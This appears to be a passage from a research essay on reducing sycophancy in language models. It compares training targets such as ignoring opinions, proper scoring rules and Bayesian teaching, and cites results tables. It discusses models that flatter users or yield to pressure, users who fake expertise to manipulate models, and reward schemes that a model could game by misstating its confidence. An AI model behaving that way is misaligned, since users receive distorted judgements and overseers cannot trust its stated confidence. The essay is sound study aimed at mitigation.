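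However, the effect of an even split depends on the kind of question. On yes-or-no questions with as many true claims as false ones, users who are right half the time give the model no information about the answer, so it learns to ignore them. On a trivia question with hundreds of possible answers, someone who names the right one half the time knows a lot, and an unsure model should take the suggestion seriously.

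Tests also need to include users who are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which a user hesitantly suggested the correct answers to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. It concludes that simply training models to be sceptical of users can make them reject true information. Models trained with its method, which aims to improve reasoning, accepted between 65% and 80% of the correct suggestions. Ma and colleagues found that models sometimes reject true information even when it comes with supporting evidence.

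### The case for ignoring opinions

Despite these problems, training a model to ignore opinions has advantages. It is simple, because the developer doesn't have to estimate how reliable anyone is and can make training examples from almost any set of questions. The resulting model is also hard to manipulate, because a user who falsely claims to be a doctor gets the same answer as anyone else.

Ignoring opinions also does little harm when few users know more than the model and the model can't tell which ones do. Suppose one user in ten has examined the patient and is as reliable as the doctor, while the other nine are guessing at random. Together they say "I think it is pneumonia" about 53% of patients who have it and 47% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.13, so the opinion should raise the model's estimate from 30% to just 33%, and a model that ignores it is almost right.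 Believing everyone would be much worse. With the informed and uninformed users in the full test described earlier, a model that believes everyone scores better than one that ignores everyone only if more than about 53% of users are informed.

A model that ignores the doctor's opinion can still use facts she reports, such as the patient's breathing rate or what she heard through the stethoscope. If she knows that the model has left her opinion out, she can also combine its reading of 30% with her examination herself.

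But ignoring opinions does little harm only when the model can't tell the users apart, and the conversation often shows who has examined the patient. If the model ignores the doctor's opinion anyway, it gives the doctor an estimate of 30% when the evidence supports 63%. For the man whose threshold is 50%, that error changes the advice from seeing a doctor to waiting.

Training a model to ignore only opinions is also difficult. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that instructions to resist users' claims also made models less willing to accept claims from experts and textbooks. Such training also protects only partly against manipulation, because someone who can't influence the model with a false opinion can still give it a false fact, such as an invented breathing rate.

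Ignoring bare opinions is therefore a reasonable default on settled public facts, but a poor one for questions about a particular patient, workplace or family.

### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both allow a model to update on evidence. The *Model Spec*'s rule that facts shouldn't vary with the phrasing of a question is closer to invariance, while the constitution's rule that uncertainty should follow evidence is closer to warranted updating.

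The Model Spec also ranks messages by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by developers' instructions and then users', while tool outputs have no authority. This ranking determines whose instructions the model follows, and it would be a mistake to use it to decide whose claims to believe. For example, a laboratory result returned by a tool may be the best evidence in the conversation, even though the model doesn't take instructions from tools. Similarly, a user's authority to request a referral letter doesn't make the user's diagnosis more likely to be right.

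OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. To measure how closely they follow it, OpenAI wrote 596 test prompts covering 225 of its points. These are mostly simple, everyday requests, so they may not show what a model does when a user keeps disagreeing.

In a 2026 passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, rising to 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. An automatic classifier made these judgements, partly by checking whether Claude maintained its position when challenged. A model should maintain its position if the user only repeats an opinion, but not if the user gives a good reason to change it. A developer who used such a classifier as a reward without checking for good reasons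 would train the model to ignore a doctor as well as a patient who is guessing.

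## Training targets that reward warranted change

A model trained for approval tends to agree with a patient who is only guessing, while one trained to ignore opinions disregards even a doctor who has examined the patient. A developer could instead ask the model for the probability of a condition, wait for the diagnosis, and score the model on how close its probability came to the truth. With the right scoring rule, the model scores best when it weights a user's opinion by how reliable users' opinions were in its training data.

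### What a proper scoring rule teaches

Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of q. It loses (1 − q)² points if the patient turns out to have pneumonia and q² points if not. This is the Brier score, the same squared difference that compared the three imaginary models earlier. If a share p of such patients have pneumonia, the model's average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

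The model can't affect the last term, so its average loss is lowest when q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper if, like this one, it makes the true probability the best answer. Some simple alternatives aren't proper. For example, if the loss were the absolute difference between q and the truth, and p were 63%, the model would lose 0.47 on average by saying 63% but only 0.37 by saying 100%.

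"Such patients" are those the model can't tell apart. It sees the question, including the X-ray, and what the user says. Its best answer is therefore the share of training cases with that question and that statement in which the claim is true:

best answer = P(claim is true | question, user's statement)

By Bayes' rule, the odds of this answer are

odds from the question alone × (rate at which training users make the statement when it is true ÷ rate at which they make it when it is false)

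The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio of the opinion, measured on the people in the training data. The developer doesn't have to supply it, because the model would score lower with any other weight. Both rates apply to cases with the same question, so the opinion of a user who only repeats what the X-ray shows has a ratio of 1, and counting that shared evidence twice would not raise the model's score.

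The table applies this to a yes-or-no question that the image leaves at 30%.

| Users in the training data | Say "pneumonia" when it is present | Say it when it is absent | Best answer after "I think it is pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Half of each, with nothing to tell them apart | 65% | 35% | 44% |

In the last row, 44% is too low for the informed users and too high for the others, but the model has no way to do better. On the earlier test with both groups, where lower scores are better, this model would score 0.194. A model that ignored every user scored 0.210, and one that told the groups apart scored 0.176.

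To tell the groups apart, the model needs cues in the training messages about which users are informed. Suppose 90% of the informed users mention having examined the patient, and 10% of the coin-tossers do too. The model should then learn to answer 59% when a user mentions an examination and 33% when the user doesn't. These cues must also stay reliable once people use the model. If coin-tossers learn that mentioning an examination makes the model agree, and they come to make up half of the users who mention one, the right answer falls to 44%, but the trained model will still answer 59%.

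*Everything Is Prediction* notes that ordinary language-model training, in which a model predicts the next word, already uses a proper scoring rule called the log loss. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, the best predictor for a mixture of tasks adapts quickly to whichever task it meets. A model would similarly have to work out from a conversation which kind of user it has. But predicting text teaches a model what people write after "I think it is pneumonia", which may often be agreement, rather than how often the patient had pneumonia. Real language models also only partly pass tests of Bayesian prediction. For example, the order of the examples in a prompt affects their answers when it shouldn't.

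### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. The model gives an answer and its confidence c that the answer is right, and earns

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model whose confidence is accurate earns the square of that confidence on average, so it should choose the answer most likely to be right. After the doctor's message, "pneumonia, 63%" earns 0.40 on average and "not pneumonia, 37%" earns 0.14.

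Damani and colleagues prove that a reward of this kind works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties have a limit. Log loss has no limit, and it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than the model's best guess. Under log loss, "pneumonia, 63%" would earn about −0.03 on average, while naming a disease the patient certainly doesn't have and giving it 0% confidence would earn exactly 0.

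The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration gap on other tasks |
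|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly closed the gap on the task used in training. On unfamiliar tasks the gap was still 21 points, about two thirds of the difference between the doctor's 63% and the patient's 30%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore describes this reward as the correct incentive for accurate confidence but not a guarantee of it. The training questions contained no users' opinions, so the experiment didn't test whether the same reward would teach a model how far to trust different users. The derivation suggests that it would if their opinions were in the data.

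Work by He and colleagues, who trained a model to answer only above a required confidence t, connects that goal to the reward that Damani and colleagues used. The model earns 1 − t for a right answer, loses t for a wrong one, and gets nothing for declining to answer. Adding up this score for every t from 0 to 1 and doubling the total gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Rewarding accurate confidence therefore prepares a model for users with any threshold, and the developer doesn't need to know which threshold each user wants.

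Other work extends the method. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has models spread their confidence over several answers, which would suit a remark that makes pneumonia more likely and heart failure less likely. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recently proposed rewards that are not proper, so a model may earn more from them by misstating its confidence.

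### Consistency with Bayes' rule

Many questions, such as whether an action is moral, never get a diagnosis to score against. Atwell and colleagues avoid the need for one by training a model towards the answer that Bayes' rule derives from its own estimates. They tried two methods on Llama 3.2 1B:

- **BayesSFT.** For each of their three tasks, they picked the 200 cases in which the model's answer, without anyone's opinion in the prompt, was closest to its Bayesian target. They then trained the model to give that answer with no opinion, with a third party's opinion and with the user's.
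- **BayesDPO.** They showed the model two candidate answers at a time and trained it to prefer the one closer to the target.

Both methods significantly reduced the distance between the model's answers and its targets. The table shows how far opinions still moved the log-odds.

| Version of the model | Third party's opinion compared with none | User's opinion compared with a third party's | User's opinion compared with none |
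|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| BayesSFT | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 |
| BayesDPO | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 |

BayesSFT removed most of the extra influence an opinion had when it came from the user, but largely by making the model respond to Maria's opinion as well. Her opinion would barely change a 30% estimate in the original model, but would raise it to about 45% after BayesSFT. The target was the same in all three conditions, so the training should have brought every shift close to zero. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question, BayesSFT increased the total effect of the user's opinion from 0.505 to 0.774, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.344. BayesSFT would still look like the better method if judged only by the user-specific shift.

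Zero would also be the wrong goal for the examining doctor, because the target gives her opinion no weight of its own.

The target also comes from the model's own estimates, so this training rewards a model for following them even when they are wrong. Atwell and colleagues partly address this with a separate correction based on known outcomes. If a model gives some cases a 30% probability and 40% of them turn out to be true, the correction multiplies its starting odds by about 1.56. It multiplies the odds the model gives after seeing the evidence by the same factor, which raises 56% to 67%. Correcting both sets of odds made the models more consistent, while correcting only the starting odds made them less consistent. Neither version corrects a mistaken belief about how common fast breathing is.

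*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) also doesn't need correct answers. It treats a model's repeated answers to one prompt as if they came from a group of people, and rewards them using the Bayesian truth serum, a method for eliciting honest answers. In its theory, a model with no sycophancy always reports its own private signal, and following the user is always a distortion. This fits the guessing patient well, but it doesn't allow for the doctor's knowledge to justify a change in the model's answer.

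### Imitating an ideal reasoner

A developer can also calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would say and train a model to copy it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. The 624 possible users differed in how much they cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. With so few possibilities, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each set of preferences after every choice.

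They trained one copy of each model on the flights users preferred, and another on the ideal reasoner's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds, when the ideal reasoner reached 81%.

| Model | Before training | Trained on users' real choices | Trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
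| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The ideal reasoner's guesses teach the model better than correct answers do, probably because luck is already averaged out of them. After one round, nobody can know which flight the user will prefer next, so the correct answer partly reflects preferences the model has had no chance to learn. With enough examples, this should average out too, and both kinds of training should lead to similar recommendations.

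The skill also carried over to tasks not used in training. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at choosing real products in a simulated shop.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the trained Gemma models. The copy that had learned from guesses agreed with the ideal reasoner 84% of the time, and the copy that had learned from real choices did so 69% of the time. When the first copy disagreed, it tended to favour the ideal reasoner's second choice over its third. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from its middle layers, and these were closer to the ideal reasoner's estimates than those of the other copy. Transplanting them into the other copy moved its recommendations closer to the ideal reasoner's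 but did not close the gap completely. The training therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and its use of them.

An ideal reasoner gives the best answers only when its assumptions hold. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 people, whose choices didn't always match their stated preferences, accuracy fell for every model. The trained language models then did better than the ideal reasoner, which had assumed that users always choose consistently. A teacher for the pneumonia question would need to assume a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each kind of user, and any mistake in those rates would carry over to the models trained on its answers. The flight task avoids this difficulty because the user's choice settles what the user prefers, and no user is mistaken about a fact.

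A poor teacher can also be hard to notice. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), models learned to solve puzzles by asking questions. Most of the teachers were Bayesian programs, but one was a large language model that solved only 0.2% of one kind of puzzle. The models it taught predicted their teacher's moves better than models with other teachers did, because its moves were the most predictable.

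### Accepting good corrections and resisting bad ones

Balanced persuasion training uses debates to teach models when to change an answer. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer later in the conversations that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, with examples balanced between keeping a right answer and giving up a wrong one.

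For comparison, the researchers trained other copies only to resist persuasion or only to accept it. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B ended with the right answer after being given an argument for the opposite one.

| Training | Started right, heard a wrong answer | Started wrong, heard the right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Only to accept | 42% | 66% | 54% |
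| Only to resist | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% | 75% |

When trained only to resist, the model lost nearly all of its ability to accept a correction. It also got no better at keeping right answers in this test, perhaps because some copies had learned to refuse to answer at all. Before balanced training, asking "Are you sure?" lowered the model's accuracy from 73% to 40%. After it, the question no longer lowered accuracy.

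To find out how a trained model decided whether to switch, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict its decisions. They got about 96% of them right using only the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities is sensible in trivia, where a model can often recognise the right answer once someone suggests it. But nothing in the X-ray makes the doctor's findings more plausible, so a model that had learned this rule would probably treat her like any other user. The debates couldn't have taught it anything else, because neither speaker had evidence that the other lacked.

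Ma and colleagues tried a similar balance with four small models, training them both to withstand pressure and to accept evidence. In seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities still did not improve together. The results were better than those from training against pressure alone, which on one fact-checking dataset reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure by 33 points but also reduced how often it accepted good evidence by about 50 points.

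Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, rewarded the two abilities separately. They asked models each question twice, with opposing sets of evidence, and recorded both answers. Then they added a user who claimed authority and pushed one side. The reward was highest for staying close to the answer the model had given on the same evidence without the user. Other terms penalised vague or merely agreeable replies. This training reduced sycophancy in all five models, and on a separate test the trained models were up to 17 points less likely to follow a suggested answer.

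However, a claim of authority should never change an answer by their definition. They count a user's pharmacological reasoning as evidence and "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pressure. The examining doctor's "I think it is pneumonia" gives no reasoning, so it would also count as pressure. One of their tests treats a patient asking whether her doctor was right as hidden pressure, although a doctor's opinion is some evidence about the patient.

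### A proposal for paired examples

None of these targets on its own teaches a model to distinguish the doctor from the patient. The design in the table combines them, and nobody has tested it. The two training examples in each pair differ in only one way, so the model can't succeed by reacting to the words "I think it is pneumonia". In every case, the X-ray alone leaves a 30% chance of pneumonia.

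| Pair | The two versions | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same claim, different speaker | A doctor who has examined the patient; a patient who is guessing | The combined judgement: 63% for the doctor, 30% for the patient | The model's own reading of the image |
| Same speaker, with and without private evidence | A doctor who has examined the patient; the same doctor repeating the model's earlier answer | The combined judgement: 63% after an examination, 30% without | The model's own reading |
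| Same evidence, different wish | A user for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm; a user for whom both are equally bad | The advice: see a doctor, or wait | Both probabilities, at 30% |
| Two-part answer | The doctor's message; the same question without it | The combined judgement: 63% with the message, 30% without | The model's own reading, at 30% |

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with a similar design. It gives a model six versions of each question, which include correct and incorrect pressure from the user and information that agrees or conflicts with the model's first answer. The benchmark doesn't use the pairs in the table, which vary what a speaker knows while keeping the claim the same.

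The first pair alone could teach a model to trust anyone who uses the word "doctor". The second pair prevents this because the title is the same in both versions. The data should also include patients who know a decisive fact, such as that the shadow is an old scar, and doctors who give opinions outside their field. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites research showing that a single rating for each source works badly, because a source's credibility depends on the claim.

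The speakers also have to be wrong at realistic rates. The doctor should say "pneumonia" for 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, and the patient should say it at random. The developer can then score the combined judgement against the diagnosis with a proper scoring rule. The best answers will be 63% after the doctor says "pneumonia" and 30% after the patient does, with no separate reward for the difference.

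The developer should assign the wishes in the third pair at random, because real wishes can be evidence. If sicker patients plead harder for good news, for example, a model trained on real pleas would be right to change its probability. The developer can score the advice separately, by how much harm it would cause a user with those priorities.

The two parts of the answer need different scoring. If the model has read the doctor's message and the developer scores both figures against the diagnosis, the best answer for both is 63%, so training would teach the model to misreport its own reading. The developer should instead train the first figure to match the one the model gives in a separate run without the opinion. This applies opinion-invariance training only to the figure that an opinion shouldn't affect. Scoring the separate run against the diagnosis keeps the model from preserving its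 mistakes.

### People who pretend to be experts

If the model gives more weight to people who have examined the patient, some users will falsely claim that they have. They could also invent a record of accurate judgments. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy, and any user can type such a figure into a prompt.

Convincing details don't always help either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a discussion in which one source supported its claim with an impossibly narrow margin of error. The made-up statistic moved the model's estimate as far as a valid one did, even though the model recognised the fabrication every time it saw the statistic alone.

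A developer can include impostors in the training data at roughly the rate expected in actual use, and give some of them detailed but impossible findings. The model should then learn both to check the details and to give unverified claims less weight. The rate may change as people learn what persuades the model, so the developer would need to keep comparing users' claims with later diagnoses.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tests an instruction telling the model to recheck its answer when a user claims expertise, but not to treat the claim itself as a reason to change it. If a user disagrees without explaining why, the model should ask for the reason. It should also accept facts about the user's own situation that only the user could know. The model would ask the examining doctor what she found, though an impostor could still invent findings.

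### Speakers whom a model might discount unfairly

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for using any cue that predicts who is right, including cues it would be unfair to use. Suppose that in the training data, users who write in imperfect English are more often guessing when they state a belief. The model may then give too little weight to what a nurse says because she writes in her second language, even though she examined the patient carefully. Philosophers use the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to believe someone less than they deserve. In the nurse's case, using the cue could be unfair to her even if it is accurate on average.

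The developer could add pairs of messages that describe the same examination and differ only in the speaker's name, dialect or spelling, and train the model to give both the same answer. The model loses little accuracy if these cues only predicted who had examined the patient, because the message already contains that information. If the cues still predict mistakes among people who have all examined the patient, ignoring them makes the model less accurate, and the developer has to decide whether equal treatment is worth that loss.

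Models may already discount users as a group. Ma and colleagues gave four models supporting notes, either as a reference or as something the user thought. All four corrected their mistakes less often when the notes were presented as the user's thoughts, and the average rate for Gemma 3 4B fell from 60% to 45%. Some of this may be reasonable, since "I think" doesn't show where a fact came from. But on the mathematics problems, the note was a worked solution that the model could check, so its source should not have mattered. Gemma's rate still fell from 76% to 52%.

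### When the reward depends on the outcome

Scoring a model by what turned out to be true seems to conflict with the principle that the evidence available at the time determines whether an update is warranted. If the doctor is wrong about a patient, a model that made the warranted update to 63% loses 0.40 points, while a model that ignored her loses only 0.09.

The warranted answer scores better on average, but the difference can take many patients to show. For patients who are guessing, the warranted answer is 30%, yet the blended answer of 44% scores better whenever the patient has pneumonia. It would take about 165 such patients for the average advantage of answering 30% to reach twice its standard error, the usual measure of how much an average varies by chance. A reward that counts only right and wrong answers is worse, because it scores 63% and 90% the same.

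If the developer has invented the speakers and knows how reliable they are, it can score the model against the calculated 63% instead of the diagnosis. This removes luck from the score, as Qiu and colleagues' ideal reasoner did, but it relies on the developer's assumptions about real doctors. Hospital records avoid those assumptions, but the final diagnosis may rest partly on the doctor's own suspicion. She will then seem more accurate than she is, and the model will learn to trust doctors too much. The diagnosis should therefore come from someone who hasn't seen her opinion.

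When nobody can check the answer, as with moral questions, a developer can only train for consistency or hope that habits learned on checkable questions carry over. Qiu and colleagues' models did apply what they had learned on flight tasks to shopping tasks, but learning someone's taste in products is very different from judging how much a relative's moral opinion should count.
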